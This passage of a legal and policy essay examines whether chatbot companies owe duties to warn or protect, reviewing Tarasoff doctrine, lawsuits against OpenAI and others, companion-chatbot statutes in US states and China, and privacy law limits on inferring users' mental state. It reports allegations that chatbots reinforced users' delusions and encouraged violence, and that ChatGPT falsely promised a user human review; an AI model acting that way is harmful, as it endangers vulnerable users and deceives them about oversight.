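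It is also unclear when a company counts as knowing what a user wrote. Moore heard the threat himself, but a chatbot company may have received a message that a classifier scored at 60% and no employee has read. The company clearly knows what a conversation contains once staff have read it, as they did before Tumbler Ridge. If only software has flagged the conversation, a court might still decide that the company should have read it, especially after dozens of flags on one account.

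Unlike a therapist, a company can't begin the process of committing a user to hospital, and a banned user can open a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. But the company controls how its chatbot replies at any hour, while a therapist isn't present for every conversation in which a patient's delusion grows. If the chatbot is part of the danger, the company can reduce that danger without telling anyone.

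Many threats made to chatbots would also not meet California's requirement of an identifiable victim. A user who writes about shooting people at an unnamed mall has threatened nobody in particular. The rule made sense when the main remedy was to warn the victim, but it fits badly when the obvious remedy is to call the police, who can visit the user without knowing whom he might attack. The court in Thompson doubted that such calls would help, partly because the police have no duty to act on them. The arrest of the Florida analyst who described killing his former girlfriend suggests that the police sometimes act anyway.

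Courts and officials have occasionally extended Tarasoff beyond medicine. In 1985, California's attorney general relied on it in an advisory opinion that structural engineers must warn the public about buildings that could collapse. However, an engineer who has inspected a cracked beam has much stronger evidence of danger than a reviewer who has read a violent story.

### Lior's narrow duty

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should adapt *Tarasoff* to AI companies but keep the duty narrow. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), she proposes that the duty should begin only after an automatic system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case, and that it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. The company might then have to restrict the account, or alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior would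 also consider extending the duty to self-harm.

She gives two main reasons. First, unlike therapists, AI companies mostly don't promise confidentiality, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations. Second, an ordinary negligence case would be about whether the company took reasonable care once it knew of a danger, so it would avoid difficult disputes over whether a chatbot is a "product" and what counts as a defect in a system nobody fully understands.

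The argument from confidentiality is weaker than it looks, because Clark worried about how patients would behave, and a user who fears exposure can also stop talking, whether or not a statute protects the conversation. Lior herself warns that a broad duty could encourage mass surveillance and, in some cases, let governments obtain private information in violation of constitutional limits on searches.

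Lior also recognises that companies would have to predict violence, which even trained therapists do badly, and that violent talk online is common enough to produce many false alarms. Limiting the duty to cases a person has reviewed would remove some false alarms, but it would not help anyone whose case never reaches a reviewer. Lior discusses Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 after what his father's lawsuit calls a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. If no employee read those flags, Lior's narrowest version of the duty would not have applied, though she presents the case as a good candidate for a duty to protect.

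### Whether looking creates a duty

A company might take on a duty by starting to monitor its users. American courts generally hold that people who volunteer to protect someone must do so with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if reliance on their promised help leads to harm. For example, a woman at a swimming pool has no duty to watch a stranger's child, but if she offers to and the father leaves because of her offer, she must take reasonable care in watching the child.

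This argument is strong where a company has made a promise. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may check on the teenager less because they expect OpenAI to alert them. If the alert never comes, they can say they relied on the promise. Someone who expects a trusted contact to hear about a crisis could make a similar claim, and so could a user like Allan Brooks, who received a false promise of human review from ChatGPT.

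Scanning that users don't know about is a much weaker basis for a duty. In Davidson v. City of Westminster (1982), police officers were watching a launderette to catch a man who had been stabbing women. They saw a suspect go in and knew a customer was inside, but did not warn her, and he stabbed her. The California Supreme Court found no special relationship and so no duty to warn. The customer had not known the officers were there, so she had not relied on them, and they had not made her situation worse. A chatbot company could argue that a user whom its classifier flagged and ignored is in the same position as that customer. The user's lawyers would reply that the chatbot had spent months talking to the user, while the officers had no such contact with the attacker or the victim.

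A duty that depends on what the company has seen gives it a reason to monitor conversations less. Lior calls this a perverse incentive, and online services once faced a similar one. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Its competitor CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, had avoided liability in an earlier case. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, partly so that websites could remove harmful material without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their chatbots write is still disputed.

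Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the dangers are well known. They could use the "should have known" part of Tarasoff, which Mosk wanted to remove. But that would push companies towards reading and reporting far too much, because a jury would judge every missed case with hindsight. A better rule would resemble California's statute for therapists and protect a company from lawsuits if it monitors carefully and follows defined steps after a credible threat, while denying that protection to any company that chose not to monitor.

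### Two kinds of claim

Most lawsuits against chatbot companies mainly allege that the chatbot made someone ill or dangerous, or helped them do harm. These lawsuits do not depend on Tarasoff, because the rule that nobody has to protect strangers applies to people who merely fail to help. A company whose product added to the danger may be liable without any special relationship, just as a carmaker is liable for bad brakes.

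Lawyers use "failure to warn" for two different things, which causes confusion here. In a product case, it usually means that the company did not tell users about its product's risks, such as the risk that long conversations could reinforce a delusion. In a Tarasoff case, it means that someone did not warn a potential victim about a dangerous person. A label on ChatGPT could address the first complaint but not the second, because it would not alert the potential victim.

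The family must also show that the chatbot's behaviour contributed to the harm in a product case, but that a warning would probably have prevented it in a Tarasoff case. Whether a warning would have prevented the harm is often guesswork, as it is with Tumbler Ridge.

| Case | Person harmed | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | The user, aged 16 | Defective product and negligence | OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused his death |
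| Soelberg's estate, federal court | The user | Defective product and no warning of its risks | Judge refused to pause or dismiss the case |
| Adams's estate, state court | The user's mother | Defective product and no warning of its risks | Still pending when the federal judge ruled |
| Jane Doe | The user's former girlfriend | Negligent decision to restore his access, and defective product | Judge kept the user's account blocked until 6 May 2026 |
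| Florida State University | Victims of a mass shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the attack | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case |

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Raine family's case is mainly about the product. The 377 alleged flags on Adam's messages might help the product claims by showing that OpenAI knew its chatbot was handling such conversations badly. They might also show that OpenAI knew about Adam in particular, which would matter if a court recognised a duty like the one in Eisel. No court seems to have decided yet whether OpenAI owed him such a duty.

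The two Soelberg cases show that the same conversations can raise separate questions about the user and a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that his mother and others were plotting against him. OpenAI has called the deaths heartbreaking and said it is improving how ChatGPT recognises distress. It asked the federal court to pause or dismiss the Soelberg estate's case because the Adams estate's case was already under way in a California state court.

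Judge Richard Seeborg refused. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a design that encouraged Soelberg to harm his mother might differ from one that encouraged him to harm himself, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. The ruling was only about whether both cases could go ahead at once. But his distinction between the two risks is similar to the one between Tarasoff and Bellah, and it could matter if either court has to decide what OpenAI should have done about Soelberg.

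The Jane Doe case is the closest to Tarasoff, because the alleged victim was identifiable and says she warned the company herself. Her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, concerns a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. In August 2025, OpenAI's system allegedly deactivated his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, an employee allegedly reviewed the account, decided the ban was a mistake and restored access, although the logs named people he was targeting and one chat was titled "Violence list expansion".

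In November Doe sent OpenAI a report identifying him as her stalker. She says he was using ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI allegedly replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. Doe sued in April, when she expected his release. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with what Doe says about the November report.

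Doe's main negligence claim is negligent entrustment, the theory that makes a person liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. This is a way around the problem of special relationships because it treats restoring the account as something OpenAI did rather than a failure to help. She also wants the court to make OpenAI warn the people its records identify as targets. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That was an emergency order about an account OpenAI had already suspended, so it provides little guidance on whether the company had a duty to warn her.

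Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, doubts that most of Doe's claims will succeed. He notes that her injuries seem to be emotional, and that courts rarely award negligence damages without physical harm. He also argues that the First Amendment usually blocks negligence claims over the content of speech. Courts have rejected suits that blamed films, songs and video games for killings and suicides. He thinks a defamation claim over the false reports might have a better chance, but her complaint didn't include one.

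Courts may not treat a chatbot's replies like a film. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question. Volokh's objection is also weaker against a claim that a company should have called the police, because that claim does not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

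A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has raised the question of a duty to warn most directly in this case. It has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The judge does not seem to have ruled yet. A decision for OpenAI might rest only on what it knew about this gunman, which would leave open what a company owes potential victims when its own staff have read the threats.

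## Laws that require chatbot providers to respond

Legislatures have moved faster than the courts. By September 2026, twelve American states and China had passed laws requiring providers of certain chatbots to respond to users in danger. Most of the American duties begin when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and a provider can often meet them by showing a crisis line number. China's rules also cover emotional dependence and require the provider to contact someone the user knows in an emergency.

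| Law | In force from | Trigger | Required response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | Lawsuits by people a violation has injured |
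| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Extreme mood swings, excessive dependence, or a clear emergency | Calming replies, reminders, or a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or intent, or keeps doing so | Refer the user, then provide "additional intervention" | Private lawsuits |
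| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer the user to crisis services | Private lawsuits under consumer law |

### The first two state laws

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. Under that standard, one missed message is not automatically a violation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025), would also have covered possible physical or financial harm to others, but the final requirement omits both.

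California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has a similar trigger. It also requires the provider to publish its protocol, and it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so complying with it would not by itself defeat a negligence claim.

From July 2027, providers must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. The figure will not measure how many people saw a referral, how many called, or how many users at risk the system missed. A provider whose chatbot also shows a helpline to users who are not at risk, such as novelists writing about crime, will report more referrals than one whose chatbot identifies risk accurately.

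It is unclear which chatbots these laws cover. California's definition depends on whether a system is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that general-purpose chatbots could meet this definition even if they weren't designed as companions, so ChatGPT probably does. New York's law depends on what a system actually does, such as remembering earlier sessions and starting emotional conversations, so ChatGPT's position there is less certain.

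Both definitions refer to lasting relationships, but both duties depend on what a user expresses about suicide or self-harm. Someone who grows manic over three months triggers neither duty if they never mention these subjects. If New York's law had covered Jim and Grok, xAI would have had to do little more than remind him every three hours that he was talking to a machine.

The laws cover users like Adam Raine, but the minimum they require might not have changed much for him, because a provider could arguably satisfy the referral requirement by giving the same answer to each alarming message.

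### Repeated signs

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In Oregon, the provider must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot gives "additional intervention" to a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define this phrase. It could mean a safety plan, a conversation with a counsellor or just a more insistent message.

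The word "continues" in Oregon's law may matter even more. Suppose a user mentions suicide on Monday, receives a helpline number, and mentions it again in a new chat on Thursday. A system that reads each chat separately would treat Thursday's message as the first. If a court ruled that the duty spans both chats, providers would need some record of earlier crises, such as OpenAI's safety summaries. Even then, the duty would cover only continued signs of suicide or self-harm, so a provider could still miss a user whose delusions were getting worse.

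Other states require providers to respond to a wider range of signs. Connecticut's law refers to "indicators of self-harm", according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. That phrase might include hints as well as plain statements. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover harm to others, while Georgia and Washington include eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tobey and colleagues say that some protocols must also cover severe emotional crises, which could include a psychotic episode, though probably only once it had become obvious.

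Some of the rules for minors may do more to address gradual decline than the crisis protocols do. Washington restricts excessive praise, prompts to return for emotional support, and messages that isolate a child from family. Oregon bars output that simulates emotional dependence. A company can follow these rules without detecting who is unwell. But terms such as "excessive praise" are vague, and the rules don't protect adults.

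Most of these laws are not yet in force. Hawaii's is, but Idaho's and Nebraska's start in July 2027, according to WashU Law. Metaverse Law says Connecticut's starts in October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues say 2027. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). More laws may follow, though Arizona's governor vetoed one bill in June.

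### Telling a parent or the emergency services

The crisis protocols in these laws direct the user to help and generally don't involve anyone else. California went further for minors on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the provider must alert the parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face legal liability for failing to act. The law, which OpenAI supported, also sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans for chatbots.

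SB 1119 makes parental alerts a legal duty. OpenAI already offered them, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found them unreliable in a test that OpenAI disputes. Because the duty begins with detection, a company whose classifier detects less has fewer parents to alert. The duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to look carefully, like New York's "reasonable efforts" requirement. A rule that allows no exceptions could also endanger teenagers who have a violent parent.

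New York's second chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, mainly regulates design. From January 2027, it bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

No state seems to require providers to tell anyone outside the conversation when the user is an adult. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required providers to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. The bill raised serious concerns about privacy and users' safety, and did not become law. OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes beyond what American statutes require for adults.

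Congress has considered several bills, but none seems to have become law. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The CHAT Act, as introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell parents immediately if a child's conversation involves suicidal thoughts. The SAFE Bots Act is part of a larger package on children's online safety. All three focus on minors, so they would do little for an adult like Jim.

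### China's rules

The broadest duty to watch for gradual decline appeared in a Chinese draft of 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) ("Request for comments on draft interim measures for human-like AI interaction services"). Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) ("Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services"), shows how much the agencies changed the draft.

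| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Watching users | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Excessive dependence | Intervene, and remind the user that the content comes from AI | Remind the user that the content comes from AI |
| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider reaches a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with help and reaches a guardian or emergency contact |
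| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and elderly users | Required from users in general |
| A user with a major safety risk | Restrict or end the user's service and report to the authorities | No equivalent duty |

The final rules are less intrusive because they drop the explicit duty to assess everyone's emotions. They also no longer require providers to report risky users to the authorities, which matters in a country where a report could have political consequences. But they also remove the requirement for a person to take over the conversation. A trained person could have asked the user what was happening before anyone phoned a relative.

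The final rules still cover some cases of gradual decline. Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and must respond when they discover signs of it. Such signs often appear only over many conversations, but the rules don't say how a provider should look for them. The required response, a pop-up saying that the reply comes from AI, is weak because most dependent users already know this. Providers must also show a separate reminder after every two hours of continuous use, whether or not the user seems unwell.

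The rules require calming replies when a user shows extreme mood swings, even without a mention of suicide. This could cover some manic users. Providers must contact someone when a user clearly shows an extreme situation that threatens life or health, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss. Including financial loss is unusual and potentially useful, since people with mania or dementia may spend or give away their savings without any thought of suicide. But it could also lead a provider to tell a relative about a competent adult's bad investment.

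Under China's rules, the provider collects a contact's details at registration. This avoids the main gap in Trusted Contact, which is that many users may never name anyone, but it gives users less choice. The rules also don't require the contact to accept the role, so an alert may reach someone who is unprepared or has since fallen out with the user.

The rules are also limited in scope, since they exclude question-answering services and work assistants unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-made personas around the date the rules took effect but kept their general assistants. Some users lost chatbots they had modelled on dead relatives. But a general assistant can also gradually become a confidant, as Grok did for Jim.

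Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the rules, arguing in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services") that the criteria for vulnerable groups are too narrow and should include a person's mental condition. That would help a middle-aged man with psychosis, who is neither a child nor elderly, but it would also require the company to infer his condition or ask him about it.

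China's fines reach 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is small compared with New York's maximum penalty, which reaches the same amount in two days. Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop offering a service, which companies probably fear more. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

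*价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"; 辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the first New York and California laws. According to 辛, American law lets adults decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats attachment itself as a risk. The final Chinese rules differ less from American law than the draft did, because they respond to most dependence with a notice. Australia, the European Union and Britain are also developing rules, but these focus on children, according to IAPP's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*.

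### Proposals to require reports of threats

None of these laws seems to require a provider to report a violent user to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, March 2026) explains that American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but does not require them to. Canadian law was similar, so OpenAI broke no law by not contacting the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Canadian ministers and British Columbia's premier have since pressed for change, but Canada does not seem to have made reporting a legal duty for chatbot companies.

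Van Dort models her proposal on the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. A provider that knows of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for the material. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and more for later failures. Under her proposal, providers would report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

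The best argument for a tipline is the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's leaders made the final decision. With a tipline, someone with no stake in the company could have looked at the same messages. Van Dort concedes, though, that her proposal might not settle cases like this one, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

The comparison with child abuse material is weakest on the number of reports. Software can match many known abuse images against a database, but it can't identify threats this way. Van Dort suggests that providers report what their algorithms flag as serious. With the illustrative classifier from the section on accuracy, this would send the experts about 8 million mistaken reports a week. Requiring reports only after a trained employee had read the conversation would make the system workable, but the company would keep much of the discretion that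 Van Dort wants to remove.

She also cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Article 18 requires hosting providers to promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article concerns suspected crimes, so it would not normally cover a suicidal user. It is also unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

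### The attorneys general investigate OpenAI

States can act without a chatbot law because their consumer protection laws generally ban unfair and deceptive practices. In June 2026, several attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating users' safety. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect users. The company was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it an extra reason to settle any doubts quickly.

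A subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law, and no result of the investigation seems to be public. In September 2025, as part of an earlier inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, that inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. Kentucky has gone further by suing Character.AI under the state's privacy and consumer laws, a case discussed in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

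The states' investigation could still obtain information that outsiders lack, such as how long OpenAI's reviewers take and how many flags they reject. The attorneys general could then compare OpenAI's public assurances about safety with what happens after its systems flag a user. A serious mismatch might support a deception claim even if no law required OpenAI to contact anyone.

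## What privacy law allows

A company may break privacy law just by looking for signs of a user's mental decline, even if it wants to help. Three acts raise different legal questions: inferring a user's mental state from their chats, keeping that inference, and telling someone else about it. A chatbot that suggests rest because a user seems exhausted has only made an inference. OpenAI's safety summaries keep such inferences for a limited time, and Trusted Contact alerts share them with another person.

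Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, proposes a similar division for regulators and argues that lawful conduct at a later stage can't make up for a fault at an earlier one. For example, a user who agrees to an alert today has not agreed to the months of secret scoring that led to it.

### Inferred health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. For health data and other special categories, Article 9 also requires the company to meet one of a short list of conditions.

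An inference that a user may be manic, drawn from their messages, seems to count as health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. The main authority is case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could name an official's partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data that could indirectly reveal sexual orientation fell under Article 9 of the GDPR.

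The case was not about health, but the court's reasoning also applies to health data. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health. The court rejected the idea that this difference in wording means health data needs a more direct link to illness, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's physical or mental health.

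In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case, the court applied Article 9 to orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. Its Advocate General had advised that the answer should depend on the circumstances, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU Lindenapotheke decision*. Because the court applied Article 9 despite that uncertainty, a chatbot company can't avoid it by arguing that a flag is only a probability. The court also held, in a 2023 case involving Meta, that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so users in the EU whom a classifier wrongly flags have the same protection as those it correctly flags.

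Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any long chat log count as health data, since most people eventually mention a headache or a bad night's sleep. Courts may later distinguish between storing text that happens to reveal an illness and running software to find one. That distinction would not help a company that monitors users for mental decline, because its software looks for signs of illness.

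### Consent and emergencies under the GDPR

Explicit consent is the most practical condition for a chatbot company to meet. The user must specifically agree to let the company infer their mental state, know why it wants to, and be free to refuse. Accepting general terms of service is not enough. Trusted Contact comes fairly close to this standard because users switch it on themselves, but agreeing to an alert about self-harm does not mean agreeing to one about mania.

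Without consent, a company might try to rely on "vital interests". This condition allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person the data describes is physically or legally unable to consent. ICO's *Vital interests*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an employee who falls unconscious after an allergic reaction. An organisation can't use this condition if the person is able to consent but refuses. According to the guidance, the condition is also less suitable for large-scale processing, so it is a poor basis for scanning millions of users to find the few in danger.

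People with suicidal thoughts or mania are often still legally capable of making decisions, and a reviewer can't establish from a chat that someone isn't. Read strictly, the rule could even prevent a company from calling an ambulance for a user who describes a suicide attempt in progress but refuses help. A regulator probably wouldn't punish a company for making that call. In 2024 the British regulator told employers that data protection law does not stop them from sharing necessary information in a mental health emergency. Companies would still be safer with a rule that explicitly allowed such calls.

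Article 9 of the GDPR lets national law permit the use of health data for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a condition for safeguarding adults at risk. It covers people who seem to need care and support, face harm and can't protect themselves because of those needs. An organisation may act without consent if, for instance, it can't reasonably be expected to get that consent. Jim lived in England, so xAI might have been able to use this condition for him, though nobody seems to have tested it on a chatbot company.

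Threats to other people are legally easier to handle. A threat to shoot a neighbour isn't necessarily health data, so Article 9 may not apply. When the aim is to protect someone else's life, the ICO suggests considering legitimate interests as the lawful basis, which does not require the user to be incapable of consenting. When Facebook left the EU out of its suicide-detection programme in 2017, many observers attributed the decision to European data protection law.

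### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Showing a helpline banner probably doesn't count, but automatically sending police to a user's home almost certainly would. If such a decision uses health data, the company must have the user's explicit consent or rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest.

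Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful. As Horiuchi notes, European guidance expects reviewers to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An exhausted reviewer who approves nearly every flag would not meet that standard. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same could be true of a risk score that reviewers almost always follow.

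A company must also complete an impact assessment before it uses health data on a large scale. The assessment has to explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users, and describe the safeguards. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. For a system that looks for mental decline, the assessment should estimate how many healthy people it will flag and what will happen to them. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish these assessments, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one for its safety summaries.

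Users in the EU can ask for a copy of their personal data, which generally includes what a company has inferred about them, and can have errors corrected. This would help a novelist whose account was wrongly flagged for violence. It could also distress someone who already believes the company is watching them.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on reforming data protection law. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing GDPR text still applied. The campaign group noyb objects that the member states' version would presume a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". That presumption would give companies a general legal basis, but would not by itself satisfy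 the extra condition for health data.

### The AI Act and written text

The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, but they do not appear to cover emotions inferred from text alone. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. It bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, this ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

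An employer's chatbot would probably be illegal if it judged stress from a worker's tone of voice, but the ban would not apply if it used only typed words. The medical exception would not cover the voice system, because the guidelines exclude general wellbeing monitoring, such as checks for burnout, from that exception.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems. They could apply to chatbots with a voice mode if the company analyses how users sound as well as what they say. The Commission also treats the way a person types as biometric, so measuring typing rhythm could bring a text chatbot under the rules.

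It is also unclear whether mania or depression counts as an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include sadness and excitement, and it excludes physical states such as fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether a mood counts.

Horiuchi criticises rules that depend on where an inference comes from. An employer could receive the same score for emotional instability from a brain-sensing headband or from an applicant's old posts, with the same consequences for the applicant. The GDPR largely avoids this problem because it protects health data whatever its source.

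### Health privacy in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal law that protects medical records, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The company behind a general chatbot is usually none of these, even if a user tells the chatbot more than they tell their doctor. HIPAA could apply when a hospital offers a chatbot to its patients, because the company behind it may be handling data for the hospital.

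The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to fill part of this gap. The act covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental or physical health, including what an algorithm infers from unrelated data. The state attorney general's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) confirms that a conclusion about someone's health can be health data even if a company draws it from ordinary purchases.

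The Act defines "collect" to include inferring and retaining, so the same rule covers both. A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the user has requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent or the same kind of necessity. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. Users can demand deletion, and the company must pass that demand on to everyone it has shared the data with.

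The Act has an exemption for investigating and reporting illegal activity, which would cover a threat to kill a former girlfriend. It has no general exemption for a medical emergency, and suicide is not a crime in Washington. HIPAA lets a hospital warn someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat, including a threat to the patient's own life. A chatbot company in Washington has no equally clear permission, though it may have less time to find another solution. The legislature could fix this by adding a narrow emergency exemption.

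The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act when a company breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of sharing users' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, after promising to keep such information private. The FTC treated even the email addresses as sensitive, because they identified people who had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. A chatbot company that promised to use flags only for safety and then sold them would risk a similar case.

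### Disclosure in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, limits when certain providers may disclose the contents of their users' communications. But a provider may give relevant messages to a government body, such as the police, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

This exception doesn't extend to relatives. A provider generally needs consent to tell a user's sister what the user wrote. OpenAI's alerts don't quote the chats, but even saying that self-harm came up may count as disclosing contents, because the Act's definition of "contents" includes the meaning of a communication. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem because the user has agreed to the alert.

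It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or that store and process data for customers. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, and courts have held that a business does not become a communication service just by receiving messages from its customers. A chatbot might still qualify as a processing service. But the Act protects contents held by such a service only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage and processing, and many chatbot companies use conversations to train their models.

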